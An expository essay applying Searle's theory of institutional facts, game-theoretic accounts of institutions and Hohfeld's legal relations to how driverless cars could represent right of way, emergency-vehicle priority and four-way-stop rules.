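# Encoding right of way and emergency-vehicle duties for driverless cars as rules of the form "X counts as Y in context C"

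## What is an institutional fact, and which facts on the road are of this kind?

An institutional fact is a fact that holds only because people accept rules that make it so. For example, it is an institutional fact that a piece of paper is money, or that a car has right of way, meaning priority over another road user where their paths conflict. The term comes from the American philosopher John Searle, who held that such facts rest on rules of the form "X counts as Y in context C". Traffic law contains many of these rules, and an automated driving system (the hardware and software that does the whole driving task without a human driver) has to act on them correctly. One way to achieve this would be to write the rules into the software in Searle's form. Researchers have built and tested parts of this approach, but no published system covers all of it.

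A driverless car is waiting at a red light when an ambulance comes up behind it, siren on and lights flashing. The car is in the ambulance's way, and its sensors can detect much of this scene. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), by the robotaxi company Waymo, says that lidar, which measures distance with laser light, captures three-dimensional shapes, cameras detect street signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar tracks speed, even through heavy rain or fog. Waymo's cars also have outside microphones, which according to Autonomous Vehicle International often pick up the direction of an approaching emergency vehicle before it comes into view.

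The car's sensors may detect a wailing sound from behind, coloured lights flashing at a certain rate, and a tall box closing at 40 km/h. The most important fact is that this is an emergency vehicle and the car should let it through, but none of these measurements contains that fact. A sharper lidar would not help, because a duty has no shape or speed to measure.

### Brute facts and statuses

Searle (1995), in *The Construction of Social Reality*, distinguishes brute facts, which hold regardless of what people accept, from institutional facts, which cannot exist without a human institution. It is a brute fact that there is snow near the summit of Everest, that a lamp is giving off red light, or that a car is moving at 40 km/h. People need a language and a unit of measurement to state the speed, but the car would move just as fast without them. By contrast, it is an institutional fact that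 the red lamp is a signal to stop.

People can be wrong about institutional facts. A twenty-dollar bill is money only because people treat it as money, yet a person who denies that it is money is mistaken. In the same way, the ambulance either has priority or does not, and software that treats it as an ordinary van when it has priority has made an error. Engineers can therefore test the software's conclusion against a correct answer.

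Searle (2006), in *Social Ontology*, illustrates the difference between the two kinds of fact with his dog. The dog can see a man carry a ball across a line, but it cannot see him score a touchdown. The dog and its owner receive the same visual input, but only the owner can represent the event at a second level, as a score in a game. Even if a trainer taught the dog to bark whenever a man with a ball crossed a line, on Searle's view the dog would still be responding only to the man, the ball and the line.

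An image-recognition network that labels part of a camera picture "ambulance" is arguably in the position of the barking dog. It responds, perhaps very reliably, to paint, lamps and shape. The label starts to represent a status only when the rest of the software ties it to what the vehicle may do and what others must do for it, and withholds that status when the lamps are flashing on a film set. Searle's point about dogs concerns minds, but an engineer need not decide whether software has one. The software only has to keep "flashing lamps" separate from "emergency vehicle", because either can hold without the other.

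Searle uses a parable to explain how a thing comes to have a status. A community builds a wall around its dwellings, which physically keeps people out. Over the years the wall decays into a line of stones, but everyone still treats the line as a boundary and nobody crosses it. The stones now do the wall's old job only because people accept that they mark a boundary. Similarly, a concrete barrier between opposing lanes physically blocks cars, while a solid painted line helps keep them apart because drivers accept it as a boundary. Searle calls the role that such a line acquires a status function.

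In Searle's formula, X is the thing, person or event that has the status Y, and C is the place, time, legal system and circumstances in which X has that status. A red lamp facing the traffic at a junction counts as a stop signal, but the same lamp over a shop door does not. The rule depends on collective acceptance, which requires people to recognise the status but not to approve of it. For example, a driver who resents a red light still recognises it as a stop signal.

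Replacing one description of Y with another that fits the same things can make a true counts-as statement false. Searle's example is money. Certain printed bills count as money in the United States, and money, people say, is the root of all evil, but it does not follow that the bills count as the root of all evil in the United States. Similarly, suppose the only emergency vehicle on the street is also the loudest vehicle there. In the right context, its lamps and siren count as making it an emergency vehicle, but they do not count as making it the loudest vehicle, which is a matter of decibels. A program that treated the two descriptions as interchangeable would get this wrong.

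### What a status is for

People assign statuses because of the powers that come with them. Searle, in *Human Social Reality and Language*, calls these deontic powers, which include rights, duties, permissions, authorisations and requirements. They give people reasons to act that do not depend on what they want. A driver who is late for work and wants to keep going still has a reason to pull over for an ambulance.

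Searle also has a more general formula for the powers themselves, "We accept (S has power (S does A))", where S is a person and A an action. An obligation is a negative power. The two formulas work together. In Searle's example, certain conditions make someone president of the United States (X counts as Y), and people who accept that status also accept that the president may command the armed forces and must report to Congress. Likewise, certain conditions make an ambulance an emergency vehicle, and that status gives it a claim to pass and others a duty to make room.

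Right of way fits the second formula better than the first, since no object on the road is the right of way. Searle allowed for such cases after the philosopher Barry Smith pointed out that a corporation has a status without being a physical thing. In these cases, the powers belong directly to the people involved.

Deontic powers also provide a test for whether a fact is institutional. The fact that today is 15 July is not institutional in Searle's sense, because in his culture it doesn't affect what anyone may or must do. The fact that today is Christmas Day is institutional, because it entitles people to a day off. Being a drunk also carries no status until the law sets criteria for it and attaches penalties. On the road, "the bus lane is in force" and "that driver is over the legal alcohol limit" are institutional facts, while "it is half past eight" and "that driver is slow" are not.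 The table applies the formula to five ordinary cases and leaves out variations between countries.

| X | Context C | Status Y | Deontic power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lamp shines red | On a signal facing traffic at a junction | Stop signal | Duty to stop |
| A strip of white paint | Across a lane, just before the junction | Stop line | Duty to wait behind it |
| A whistle sounds | An officer directing traffic blows it | Traffic command | Duty to obey |
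| A person has passed the driving test and holds a licence | The state that issued the licence | Licensed driver | Permission to drive |
| An ambulance uses its siren and flashing lights | An urgent call on a public road | Emergency vehicle | Claim on others to make way |

The American philosopher John Dewey discussed the traffic officer's whistle in *Experience and Nature* in 1925, before Searle proposed his formula. Testa (2016), in *Dewey’s Social Ontology*, reads the passage as an early case of "X counts as Y in context C". Dewey observed that the sound is a single event, at a particular place and time, with both physical and mental effects. Cars move differently from how they would have moved, and some drivers are pleased while others are annoyed. For Dewey, the whistle's meaning lies in the more secure coordination of movement that it serves, under "a legal order incarnate in the whistling",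 rather than in any or all of these effects. A microphone would record much the same sound from a football referee in a nearby park, so a car that has to obey the officer and ignore the referee needs some way to represent the context that distinguishes them.

### Declaring and stacking

A status has to be created, and for Searle the basic way to do this is by declaration, a speech act that makes something the case by representing it as being the case. The chair adjourns a meeting by saying "the meeting is adjourned". Often a finding of fact comes first. An examiner finds out whether an applicant can drive, and on that basis the authority gives the applicant the status of licensed driver. Where the law leaves the grading of calls to dispatchers, a dispatcher who grades a call as urgent does something similar for the ambulance.

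Not every status needs a rule behind it, though. Searle admits that people sometimes begin to treat someone as the boss without any procedure for appointing one. Similarly, a bystander may wave cars past a wreck after a crash. If drivers come to treat the bystander as entitled to direct them, the bystander has a status of sorts that no rule in the traffic code provided. A car with a fixed list of counts-as rules would have no rule from which to infer that status.

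Often nothing in a person or object shows its status, so societies use what Searle calls status indicators, such as police uniforms, wedding rings and driver's licences. An ambulance's lamps and siren indicate its status to everyone nearby, but in the table above they also help create that status. The law on emergency vehicles determines whether they help create the status or only indicate it, which matters when a siren fails.

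The formula gets most of its reach from repetition. Making certain noises counts as uttering an English sentence, uttering certain sentences counts as making a promise, and making certain promises counts as entering a contract. At each step the Y of one rule becomes the X of the next, or in Searle's notation Y1 = X2, Y2 = X3 and so on upward. For the ambulance, a simplified stack might run as follows:

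1. A van with certain equipment and the right registration (X1) counts as an ambulance (Y1) in a given legal system.
2. An ambulance (X2) counts as an emergency vehicle (Y2) while it is on an urgent call with its lights and siren on.
3. An emergency vehicle (X3) counts as having right of way (Y3) over the car ahead when that car is in its path.

Each step has its own context and can fail in its own way. An ambulance driving back to its station keeps the first status but loses the second. One that is on a call three streets away has the second status but does not yet have right of way over this particular car. Software that went straight from "flashing lights" to "pull over" would ignore these differences, and it would be hard to tell afterwards which step had gone wrong. Searle also notes that no institutional fact exists in isolation. The ambulance's status depends on the statuses of its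 licensed driver, the service that employs the driver and the authority that registered the van.

All of these are counts-as rules, which philosophers also call constitutive rules. They differ from regulative rules, which require, forbid or permit conduct. Searle's example of a regulative rule is "drive on the right-hand side of the road", which regulates driving, something people could do before the rule existed. The rules of chess, by contrast, make it possible to play chess. Searle (2015) adds in *Status functions and institutional facts* that a regulative rule stays on the level of the conduct it regulates, while a counts-as rule introduces a new level. In a program, a counts-as rule takes in facts and outputs a further fact, for instance that this is an emergency vehicle. A regulative rule takes in that fact and outputs a requirement to make way. "Make way for emergency vehicles" therefore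 can't be applied until another rule has established that something is an emergency vehicle. Searle's critics dispute how deep the distinction goes, and Searle himself denies that driving on the right is an institution in the way that property is, so it is still unclear how well the formula suits traffic law.

### Where a status would sit in the car

The classical automated driving system is a chain of modules. As *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes it, one layer combines sensor measurements with a stored map to work out exactly where the car is. A prediction module then forecasts the paths of other road users over the next several seconds. The planner, which chooses the car's next movements, uses the forecast to generate a safe and comfortable path, and a control layer turns that path into steering, throttle and braking. The map holds meanings as well as geometry. When it marks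 a strip of asphalt as a lane, it stores a status that somebody assigned before the car set out. The map cannot store an ambulance's status in advance, because that status may begin and end within minutes.

Newer systems learn much of this chain from data. In the purest version, a single model turns raw sensor data directly into control commands, a design that *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) contrasts with the modular one. Many systems lie in between, and *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, argues that even designs called "end-to-end" retain structure. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a hybrid system, with a fast component that fuses camera, lidar and radar data, and a slower vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, that interprets rare scenes such as a vehicle on fire. Both feed a decoder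 that predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car, and a separate layer checks each proposed path. Between its learned components, the system also keeps explicit descriptions of the scene, which Waymo lists as "objects, semantic attributes, and roadgraph elements".

A status would have to enter after the system has recognised the object and before it predicts and plans. It could be an attribute of a tracked vehicle (this one is an emergency vehicle, as of two seconds ago) or a relation between two road users (the ambulance has right of way over this car). Waymo's semantic attributes seem suited to storing it, though the company does not say which attributes it uses. Both the planner and the prediction stage need the status, the latter because drivers in the next lane are likely to pull aside for an ambulance and unlikely to do so for a delivery van. Any layer that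 checks paths against traffic law also needs it, since the lawful path may depend on who is behind. In a purely end-to-end model, an engineer may be unable to locate the status at all.

An entry in the car's memory is a record of the ambulance's status, not the status itself. Searle makes this point about blindfold chess, where the players use symbols that represent the pieces without being pieces, and about bank computers, whose magnetic traces represent money in the same way. The car's software does not give the ambulance its priority and cannot take it away. The ambulance still has priority even if the software never makes the entry and the car stays in its way.

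## Does Searle's formula fit traffic rules at all?

Most traffic rules seem to be the wrong kind of rule for Searle's formula by his own distinction, because they regulate driving rather than make it possible. Almäng argues in *Legal Facts and Dependence on Representations* that traffic rules are not counts-as rules, since a person can apparently drive a car while violating all of them. Someone who breaks every rule of chess, however, is not playing chess.

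Searle denies that driving on the right is an institution, because it does not generate rights and duties as property does. Legal penalties aside, he drives on the right only because everybody else does. If all traffic law were like this, engineers could write it as a list of commands and ignore "X counts as Y in context C".

### Statuses inside commands

Many traffic rules are like this. "Keep to the right" and "slow down in fog" apply to driving directly, without first giving anything a status. Other commands depend on a status. Searle originally gave regulative rules the form "Do X" or "If Y do X", as Hindriks quotes him in *Constitutive Rules, Language, and Ontology*. The condition Y can involve a status, as in "If an emergency vehicle approaches, make way", where "emergency vehicle" is the status. People could drive without traffic rules, but failing to yield to an emergency vehicle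 is possible only where such rules exist.

Three terms in traffic codes may name statuses: priority road, emergency vehicle and driver. A priority road can look exactly like the road that crosses it, but a sign gives it priority, so drivers on the other road have to wait. Without a rule behind it, the sign would not oblige anyone to wait. In a country with no traffic law, a van could still speed through town with its siren on, but nobody would have a duty to make way for it. "Priority road" and "emergency vehicle" therefore both pass Searle's test for a status, since they change what people may or must do.

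"Driver" is a less clear case. In an ordinary car the driver is whoever is steering, which is a brute fact. "Licensed driver" is a status, but in his exchange with Barry Smith, Searle said that the whole purpose of the rule behind it is to base the status on the ability to drive, which is not a matter of convention. Nobody is steering a driverless car, so if the law imposes duties on a driver, as the road traffic treaties do, some rule has to settle who or what counts as one.

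Gestures and signals work in the same way. Hindriks takes an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, in which extending an arm out of the window while driving counts as signalling a turn. The same gesture from a parked car does not signal a turn, because the context is different. *Regulatory Artifacts* (Lorini, Moroni and Loddo, 2022) makes a similar distinction between road fixtures. A speed bump slows cars by its shape, whatever anybody thinks it means, whereas a traffic light's physical structure cannot regulate anybody without counts-as rules that give the colours their meaning. A driverless car can therefore deal with a speed bump using geometry alone, but not with a traffic light.

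The two kinds of rule also allow different kinds of failure. Searle found it hard to see how anyone could violate the rule for what constitutes checkmate. Hindriks explains that this is because such a rule classifies things and does not itself impose an obligation. Similarly, a driver can disobey the duty to make way for emergency vehicles, but can only misapply the rule for which vehicles count as emergency vehicles. In software, disobeying the duty would be a bad manoeuvre and misapplying the classification would be a false entry in the car's memory, so an engineer would look for them in different places.

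The sociologist Anthony Giddens objected that every rule is both regulative and constitutive. A rule that workers must clock in at 8 a.m. regulates their work, but it also helps make the firm an industrial bureaucracy. Hindriks replies that Giddens is using "constitutive" in a looser sense: the practice would not exist without such rules, but they do not assign a status to any particular thing. "Keep to the right" helps constitute orderly traffic in this looser sense, but it gives a program no new fact to infer about any car or road. Searle's formula therefore fits only the statuses that many of a traffic code's commands mention.

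### Rewriting a status as a command

Even that part may be only a matter of vocabulary. The philosopher Geoffrey Warnock thought it often more or less accidental whether a language has a special term that goes with a rule. In *Institutions, rules, and equilibria*, Hindriks and Guala (2014) show how to add or remove such a term. They imagine a society in which the first person to occupy a piece of land has the exclusive right to use it, a rule that does not mention property. Introducing the word "property" lets them split the rule in two. A base rule gives the conditions for the status (land is the property of whoever first occupies it), and a status rule gives its consequences (the owner has the exclusive right to use it). On their account, Searle's formula expresses these two rules together once someone spells out what Y involves.

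Applied to an ambulance, with the conditions simplified, the procedure gives these rules:

- **Base rule:** If a vehicle is on an urgent call with its lights and siren on, it is an emergency vehicle.
- **Status rule:** If a vehicle is an emergency vehicle, other drivers must make way for it.
- **Rule without the status:** If a vehicle is on an urgent call with its lights and siren on, other drivers must make way for it.

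Drivers who follow the rule without the status behave exactly like drivers who follow the other two rules. Hindriks and Guala take two tests for a harmless definition from the logician Nuel Belnap. People must be able to do without the new term, and the term must not let them derive any new conclusions except ones that use the term itself. The definition of "emergency vehicle" used here passes both tests.

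In the companion paper *A Unified Social Ontology*, Guala and Hindriks (2014) ask why people name some institutions and not others. People could call driving on the left "leftism", but the name would save nothing because a single command fully describes the practice. Property is worth naming because it brings many rights with it. "Emergency vehicle" is also worth naming if several kinds of vehicle can qualify and several duties follow.

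Statuses are still real. Hindriks compares them to electrons, which existed before physicists had a word for them and would still exist if physicists no longer needed the word. On his view, people who accept only the rule that doesn't mention the status have still given certain vehicles that status. An engineer who writes only that rule has still put the status in the program without naming it.

Searle replied in 2015 that the reduction fails. Hindriks and Guala begin with a pair of strategies for two players, which amount to "use the land if you occupied it first, and do not use it if the other player did". They then summarise the pair as a right to exclusive use. Searle asks where the right came from. An instruction to use something does not entail a right to it, and real owners do not have to use their land. Likewise, "go on green, wait on red" can describe how two drivers behave without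 implying that either has a claim on the other. Searle concludes that because regulative rules only govern conduct, no set of them can create a status.

Searle is correct that a right does not follow from the bare strategies. But his objection is weaker against the ambulance example, because the rule without the status already contains the word "must". Guala and Hindriks also give versions of their land rules that contain permissions and prohibitions from the start, and Hindriks accepts that the rewriting needs concepts such as right and obligation. The rewriting removes the name of the status but keeps the deontic power. Since traffic codes already state duties and permissions, an engineer can rewrite their statuses as commands, as long as the program can distinguish what a driver must do from what drivers usually do.

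The two sides also disagree about where right of way belongs. Replying to Searle and other critics in *Understanding institutions*, Hindriks and Guala (2015) see continuity between simple rules of precedence and institutions such as property, marriage and money. Searle thought first-come ownership was a poor model of property and a better model of getting a seat on a bus. Right of way is a rule of precedence, but the law also attaches duties to it, so it has something in common with both bus seats and property.

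### Two cars at a crossing

Hindriks and Guala hold that institutions are rules in equilibrium. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. To apply this to right of way, suppose two cars approach a crossing on different roads, and each driver can go or wait. In the invented payoffs below, a crash is far worse than a delay. Car A's payoff comes first.

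| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | −10, −10 | 2, 1 |
| **A waits** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

If the other driver waits, going is worth 2 and waiting is worth 0. If the other driver goes, waiting is worth 1 and going is worth −10. There are therefore two stable outcomes in which each driver makes a definite choice: A goes and B waits, or B goes and A waits. Each driver would rather be the one who goes, and the table gives no basis for choosing between them.

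Without a signal, the only equilibrium in which both drivers follow the same strategy is one where each goes at random, with some probability p. Going then earns −10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 12p on average, while waiting earns p. Drivers will choose at random only if both options earn the same on average, so 2 − 12p = p and p = 2/13. Each driver earns 2/13 on average, or about 0.15.

We can now add a fair traffic light, which gives each road green half the time and the other road red. A driver with a green light expects the other to wait, so she gets 2 by going and 0 by waiting. A driver with a red light expects the other to go, so he gets 1 by waiting and −10 by going. Neither can gain by disobeying, and each gets 1.5 on average, almost ten times as much as without the light. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, because the players tie their strategies to a shared signal.

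A coin toss helps because both sides see it, not because it is random. In Guala and Hindriks's example, two tribes decide whether to graze a pasture either by each tossing a private coin or by both watching one public toss. The table shows the same contrast at the crossing.

| How the drivers decide | Crash | Both wait | One goes | Average payoff each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each tosses a fair coin in private | 25% | 25% | 50% | −1.75 |
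| Each goes with probability 2/13 | 2.4% | 71.6% | 26.0% | 0.15 |
| Both obey a fair traffic light | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.5 |

In Hindriks and Guala's land game, a shared signal also raises the average payoff to 1.5, but only from 1, because a player who leaves the land alone gets 1 whatever the other player does.

The game explains, without the word "status", why drivers obey a light at a busy crossing when no police officer is watching, and why a fairly arbitrary signal will do. The light does not have to be fair. If it favoured one road 90% of the time, the drivers would average 1.9 and 1.1, and still neither would gain by disobeying. If it always favoured the same road, that road would in effect be a priority road, with payoffs of 2 and 1.

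The game also shows when a driver should not rely on a green light. If the other driver will run the red light with probability e, the expected payoff is 2 − 12e for going and e for waiting, so going is better only while e is below 2/13, or about 15%. A driverless car with a green light should wait if a truck on the other road is coming too fast to stop. The car therefore has to predict what the truck will do as well as work out who has priority.

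Hindriks and Guala do not count every such equilibrium as an institution. Males of the woodland butterfly *Pararge aegeria* compete for patches of sunlight, and after a brief skirmish the one that was there first nearly always keeps the patch. This solves a problem much like the one at the crossing, but the butterflies cannot adopt a different solution. People can, because they represent their rules in symbols and can follow new ones. By this standard, a car whose response to red lights is fixed by its training is rather like the butterfly, while one that can read in a new priority rule is closer to a human driver.

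### Duties that the payoffs miss

At three in the morning, the other road may be empty as far as the driver can see. Going then has a payoff of 2 and waiting has a payoff of 0, whatever the colour of the light, but the driver still has a duty to stop at red. Searle makes the same point about promises. He argues that a person who makes a promise has an obligation to keep it even if most people break most of theirs. If people kept their promises only because everybody else did, they would have no reason to keep them once others stopped. He concludes that equilibria are neither necessary nor sufficient for institutions. They are not sufficient because men rowing a boat together, for example, may be in equilibrium without having created an institution of rowing.

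The duty to make way for an ambulance is even harder to derive from self-interest. At a crossing, a driver has a selfish reason to let the ambulance go first, because they might otherwise crash. That reason largely disappears when the ambulance is stuck behind the car. The ambulance driver won't ram the car, so a selfish driver could stay put.

Guala and Hindriks deal with such cases by subtracting a penalty, delta, from the payoff for breaking a rule. If pulling aside lowers a driver's payoff by 1 because of lost time, any delta greater than 1 makes pulling aside the better choice. They leave open the source of the penalty, which could be a fine, a guilty conscience or other people's resentment. A large enough delta produces the right behaviour, but it reduces the duty to a penalty weighed against lost time, so a driver in enough of a hurry would have no reason left to make way. On Searle's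 account, that driver would still have an obligation to make way, although people often ignore their obligations.

Another gap appears where the written rule and the equilibrium differ. Hindriks and Guala describe American highways with an official limit of 65 mph where many cars travel at between 65 and 75. Drivers know that the police tolerate small excesses, so the effective limit settles at around 75. They accept that any adequate theory must also account for the written limit of 65. A driverless car needs the official limit to determine what the law permits and the effective limit to predict the surrounding traffic.

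Perhaps the two sides are answering different questions. Hindriks and Guala cite the economist Robert Sugden's work as an example of the equilibrium approach. Sugden defends the approach as a way to explain conventions but grants that it may not be a theory of institutions. Hodgson (2015), in *On defining institutions*, similarly separates defining institutions from understanding them. For a driverless car, equilibrium theory is more useful for predicting what other drivers will do, and Searle's theory is more useful for working out what the car and other road users owe each other.

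### A speed limit in a database

Searle's formula needs an X, and Smith objected that some statuses do not have one. In his exchange with Searle, he argued that a written record of a debt is not the debt. Debts can exist without a record, and erasing every trace of one, even from people's memories, would not cancel it. The border of Colorado follows no line of paint or posts, and air traffic corridors are volumes of space with no physical edges.

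Searle gave two answers that matter for traffic law. First, X does not have to last as long as Y. Someone who makes a promise on Tuesday finishes speaking in seconds but is still bound by it on Friday. Second, he thought the air corridor does have an X, an actual area over part of the earth.

Suppose a road authority can set a speed limit by entering it in a database, without putting up a sign. On Tuesday it lowers the limit on a street from 50 km/h to 30, and nothing on the street changes. By Smith's argument, the database entry may not be the X, because it may only represent the limit, as the copy in a car's map certainly does. By analogy with Searle's air corridor, the street itself is a better candidate for the X, so the rule would be "this street counts as a 30 km/h zone". The street got that status from the authority's decision, which, like the promise, was over as soon as it was made.

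Lorini and colleagues suggest a test for whether an object creates a status or only indicates it. In their example, a wall creates a political boundary only if the boundary ceases to exist when the wall does. The same test works for the database. If someone accidentally deletes the entry and the limit lapses, the entry created the limit, but if drivers still have to keep to 30, the entry only recorded it. The answer depends on the law behind the database, and it determines what happens if a clerk types 80 instead of 30. If the entry creates the limit, the limit is 80 until somebody corrects it. If the entry only records an official order, the limit is still 30, and every car that relies on the database may be speeding.

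Two databases may also conflict. Smith imagined forged dollars that pass as genuine in Albania but not in an American bank, and asked what gives the bank priority. Searle answered that people have preferred criteria for what counts as a dollar, and that these should prevail over mistaken practice. He added that real disputes about borders and ownership are for judges and lawyers to settle, and that he was not offering an algorithm for resolving them. A car cannot wait for a court ruling, so its designers have to decide beforehand which database it should use.

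### Accepting a status or tracking it

For Searle, statuses depend on collective acceptance, which rests on a biological capacity that people share with other social animals. A driverless car presumably lacks this capacity, but it does not have to create or sustain the ambulance's status, because people already do that. An anthropologist can work out who owns which field in a village without being a party to its rules. The car could work out traffic law in a similar way, except that it also has to act on its conclusions.

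Equilibrium theory requires even less of the car. Hindriks and Guala define collective acceptance as whatever attitudes institutions turn out to need, and in their reply to critics they do not claim that collective intentions are necessary for coordination. The other driver at the crossing needs the car to stop reliably at red, whether or not the car accepts anything. Under both theories, the car therefore only needs to track what people accept.

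According to Almäng, people usually accept general criteria for a status rather than each particular case. For example, Americans accept that anyone born in the United States is a citizen, so people most Americans have never heard of are citizens. Similarly, an ambulance can have priority even though no driver nearby has noticed it. A driverless car should therefore apply the accepted criteria to the facts rather than simply copy other drivers.

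Almäng also separates a thing's status from its function, meaning what it can do within an institution. Shopkeepers may accept a forged dollar, which then functions as money without having that status, or refuse a damaged bill that is still genuine money. Similarly, drivers may all pull aside for a prankster with blue lamps on a private car but fail to do so for a real ambulance with a faint siren. A driverless car needs information about a vehicle's status to determine what duties apply, and about the vehicle's function to predict what other drivers will do. Letting the prankster through would probably be sensible too, but as a precaution rather than a duty.

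Sometimes no general criterion determines who has a status. In Almäng's example, General Pinochet became president of Chile because people came to treat him as president, not because he met any condition in the legal code. The bystander who waves cars past a wreck is a similar case. To recognise the bystander's status, the car would have to notice that other drivers are following the bystander's signals.

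## What is right of way, and who owes it when nobody is driving?

Official texts differ on whether right of way is a privilege, a right or a duty. Section 525 of California's Vehicle Code defines it as "the privilege of the immediate use of the highway". The Uniform Vehicle Code, a model law that many American states have borrowed from, defines it as a right to proceed lawfully ahead of another road user when the two might collide unless one lets the other go first. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic instead defines a duty to "give way", which under Article 1 means not continuing or starting to move again if this might force other drivers to change speed or direction abruptly. The rules of the UK Highway Code do not give anyone right of way in any circumstance, and only advise people when to give way.

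### Claims, duties, privileges and powers

The American legal scholar Wesley Hohfeld argued in 1913 that lawyers were using the word "right" for several relations, and gave each its own name. A has a claim against B when B owes A a duty, so a claim and a duty are the same relation seen from opposite sides. A has a privilege to do something when A has no duty to B not to do it. A has a power when A can act to change people's claims, duties or privileges. For example, a police officer who waves a line of cars through a red light removes their duty to stop.

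A privilege puts no duty on anyone else. Two pedestrians who spot a coin on the pavement each have a privilege to pick it up, and neither has to hold back for the other. If right of way were only a privilege, two drivers could both have it at the same junction, and neither would have to wait. California avoids this because other sections of its code require drivers to "yield the right-of-way" in particular situations, which supplies the claim that section 525 leaves out.

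| Text | What it describes | In Hohfeld's terms |
|---|---|---|
| California Vehicle Code, section 525 | Using the road immediately | Privilege |
| Uniform Vehicle Code | Going ahead of someone who might otherwise collide with you | Claim, plus a privilege to proceed |
| Vienna Convention, Article 1 | Not making others brake or swerve abruptly | Duty |
| UK Highway Code | When to give way | Duty, with the matching right denied |

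The Highway Code is hard to fit into this scheme, because a duty to another driver should give that driver a claim. Perhaps drivers owe the duty to the public, and the police are responsible for enforcing it. For an engineer, it is more useful to read the Code as denying drivers any privilege to keep going regardless of what others do. If B should wait for A and fails to, A still has to brake if she can. A car's software therefore needs separate entries for "B must wait for A" and "A may go now", because the first can be true while the second is false.

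The Vienna definition is the easiest to test with sensors, because it describes an effect on the other car. Suppose a car needs three seconds to cross a road on which another car is approaching at 50 km/h. If the approaching car is 40 metres away, it has to slow at only about 0.4 m/s², which takes little more than lifting off the accelerator, so the crossing driver has given way. At 20 metres it has to brake hard, at 4.8 m/s², so the crossing driver has failed to give way. At 30 metres it has to slow at 2.6 m/s². The treaty has no number for "abruptly", so an engineer would have to choose one before a program could judge this last case.

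### A relation between two road users

The Uniform Vehicle Code's definition mentions two road users because right of way is a relation between them. A car turning right at a junction may have priority over a van on the side road but owe it to a pedestrian on the crossing. "This car has right of way" is therefore incomplete, like "this car is longer". Right of way also depends on place and time. Once the car has gone, the van no longer has to wait for it, and if they meet again at the next junction, the van may have priority.

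A program can store this as a fact with four slots, priority(A, B, place, time). In Searle's formula, X is then an ordered pair of road users, and Y is the first having priority over the second. A single yes-or-no entry for "we have right of way" would not record whom the car has priority over, so the car in the example might drive at the pedestrian because the van was waiting.

### Four cars at a four-way stop

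At an American four-way stop, every approach has a stop sign. Two counts-as rules cover most of what happens there:

1. If A stopped before B, A counts as having priority over B.
2. If A and B stopped at the same time and A is on B's immediate right, A counts as having priority over B.

The context is a junction with stop signs on every approach, where both cars are still waiting and their paths cross. A regulative rule then forbids a driver from entering while a car with priority over theirs is waiting to go. The tie rule is in section 21800 of the California Vehicle Code, although that section refers to cars entering the junction rather than stopping at the line. Drivers learn to go in order of arrival and expect others to do the same.

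Each car in the table below is named after the side it comes from, and all of the cars are going straight. The car from the south is heading north, so the car from the east is on its right.

| Cars that stop at the same time | Who waits for whom | Who can go first |
|---|---|---|
| South and north | Nobody, as their paths do not cross | Both |
| South and east | South for east | East |
| South, east and north | South for east, east for north | North |
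| All four | South for east, east for north, north for west, west for south | Nobody |

With four cars, each has priority over one neighbour and must yield to the other, so four drivers who all obeyed the rules would wait indefinitely. A program that derived these four priorities would be applying the rules correctly, but priority between pairs of cars doesn't always produce an order in which everyone can go.

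Exact ties among four cars must be rare, but a program that treats near-ties as ties can produce the same deadlock from four different arrival times. Suppose it treats any gap under half a second as a tie, and the cars stop in the order south, east, north, west, 0.4 seconds apart. South and east tie, so east has priority over south. Likewise, north has priority over east, and west over north. But south stopped 1.2 seconds before west, so south has priority over west, and every car has to wait for another. If the cars had stopped in the order south, west, north, east with the same gaps, there would be no deadlock.

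Cutting the tolerance to a millisecond would nearly always produce an order of arrival, but only the driverless car could detect it. The other drivers would still see a tie, and right of way is a status that depends on what people accept.

Human drivers often end a standoff with a wave. If the driver from the east waves the south car through, she gives up her claim to have it wait for her, which in Hohfeld's scheme is arguably an exercise of a power. The south car goes first, then the west car, which no longer has a car on its right, then the north car, and finally hers. A driverless car could also give up its claim by holding back or flashing its lights, but only if the other drivers understood what it was doing and didn't think it had broken down.

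### A rule that right of way is given, not taken

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a proposal from Intel's Mobileye division, is a set of rules that would prevent all collisions if every car followed them. One of the rules, that right of way is given, not taken, would also leave the four cars stuck. Mobileye worked out the details as equations of motion. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, translated several of the rules into a deontic logic, a logic of obligation and permission, to find out what follows from them.

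Their logic treats time as a tree of possible futures, each with a value. An action rules out some futures and leaves others open. A car "sees to it" that something happens if it happens in every future its action leaves open. An action is optimal if no alternative beats it whatever the other road users do. The car ought to see to something if all of its optimal actions guarantee it.

The first defect is visible without formal logic. The rule forbids taking right of way but does not oblige anyone to give it, so traffic could stop even if every car complied. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore add that some car must get right of way.

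The second, less obvious defect appears when a car cannot stop. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas first define taking right of way as proceeding when some other car has not given way. A car that must not take right of way therefore ought to ensure that either it does not proceed or every other car gives way. They also prove that if a car ought to ensure "P or Q", and P has become impossible, then it ought to ensure Q. So a car that is sliding on a wet road and cannot avoid entering the junction ought to make every other car give way. They call this unreasonable because the car has no control over the others.

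Under their repair, each car ought to see to it that it never proceeds without right of way, and all the cars as a group ought to see to it that one of them has it. The four-way stop lacks this group duty, because traffic law requires each of the four drivers to wait for a neighbour but doesn't require them jointly to sort out who goes.

The group duty resolves the standstill, but the sliding car still seems to be a problem. "If you do not have right of way, do not proceed" is logically equivalent to "do not proceed, or have right of way". If the car cannot avoid proceeding, the same proof gives it a duty to obtain right of way, which is hardly more reasonable than the duty it replaced.

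Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's approach to the rule against hitting the car in front looks like a better repair. They consider a duty to refrain from deliberately causing a collision, where a car does something deliberately only if it could have done otherwise. A sliding car cannot do otherwise, so on this version it would not be taking right of way. This approach works here only if priority is already settled when the car makes its choice. Counts-as rules about who stopped first settle priority in advance, but the other drivers' intentions do not.

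In the first version above, other drivers give a car right of way, so a car facing a green light would lack it whenever someone was about to run the red. In traffic law, the signal gives the car right of way, and the person who runs the red violates it. The car should brake in either case, but only the legal version explains who was at fault.

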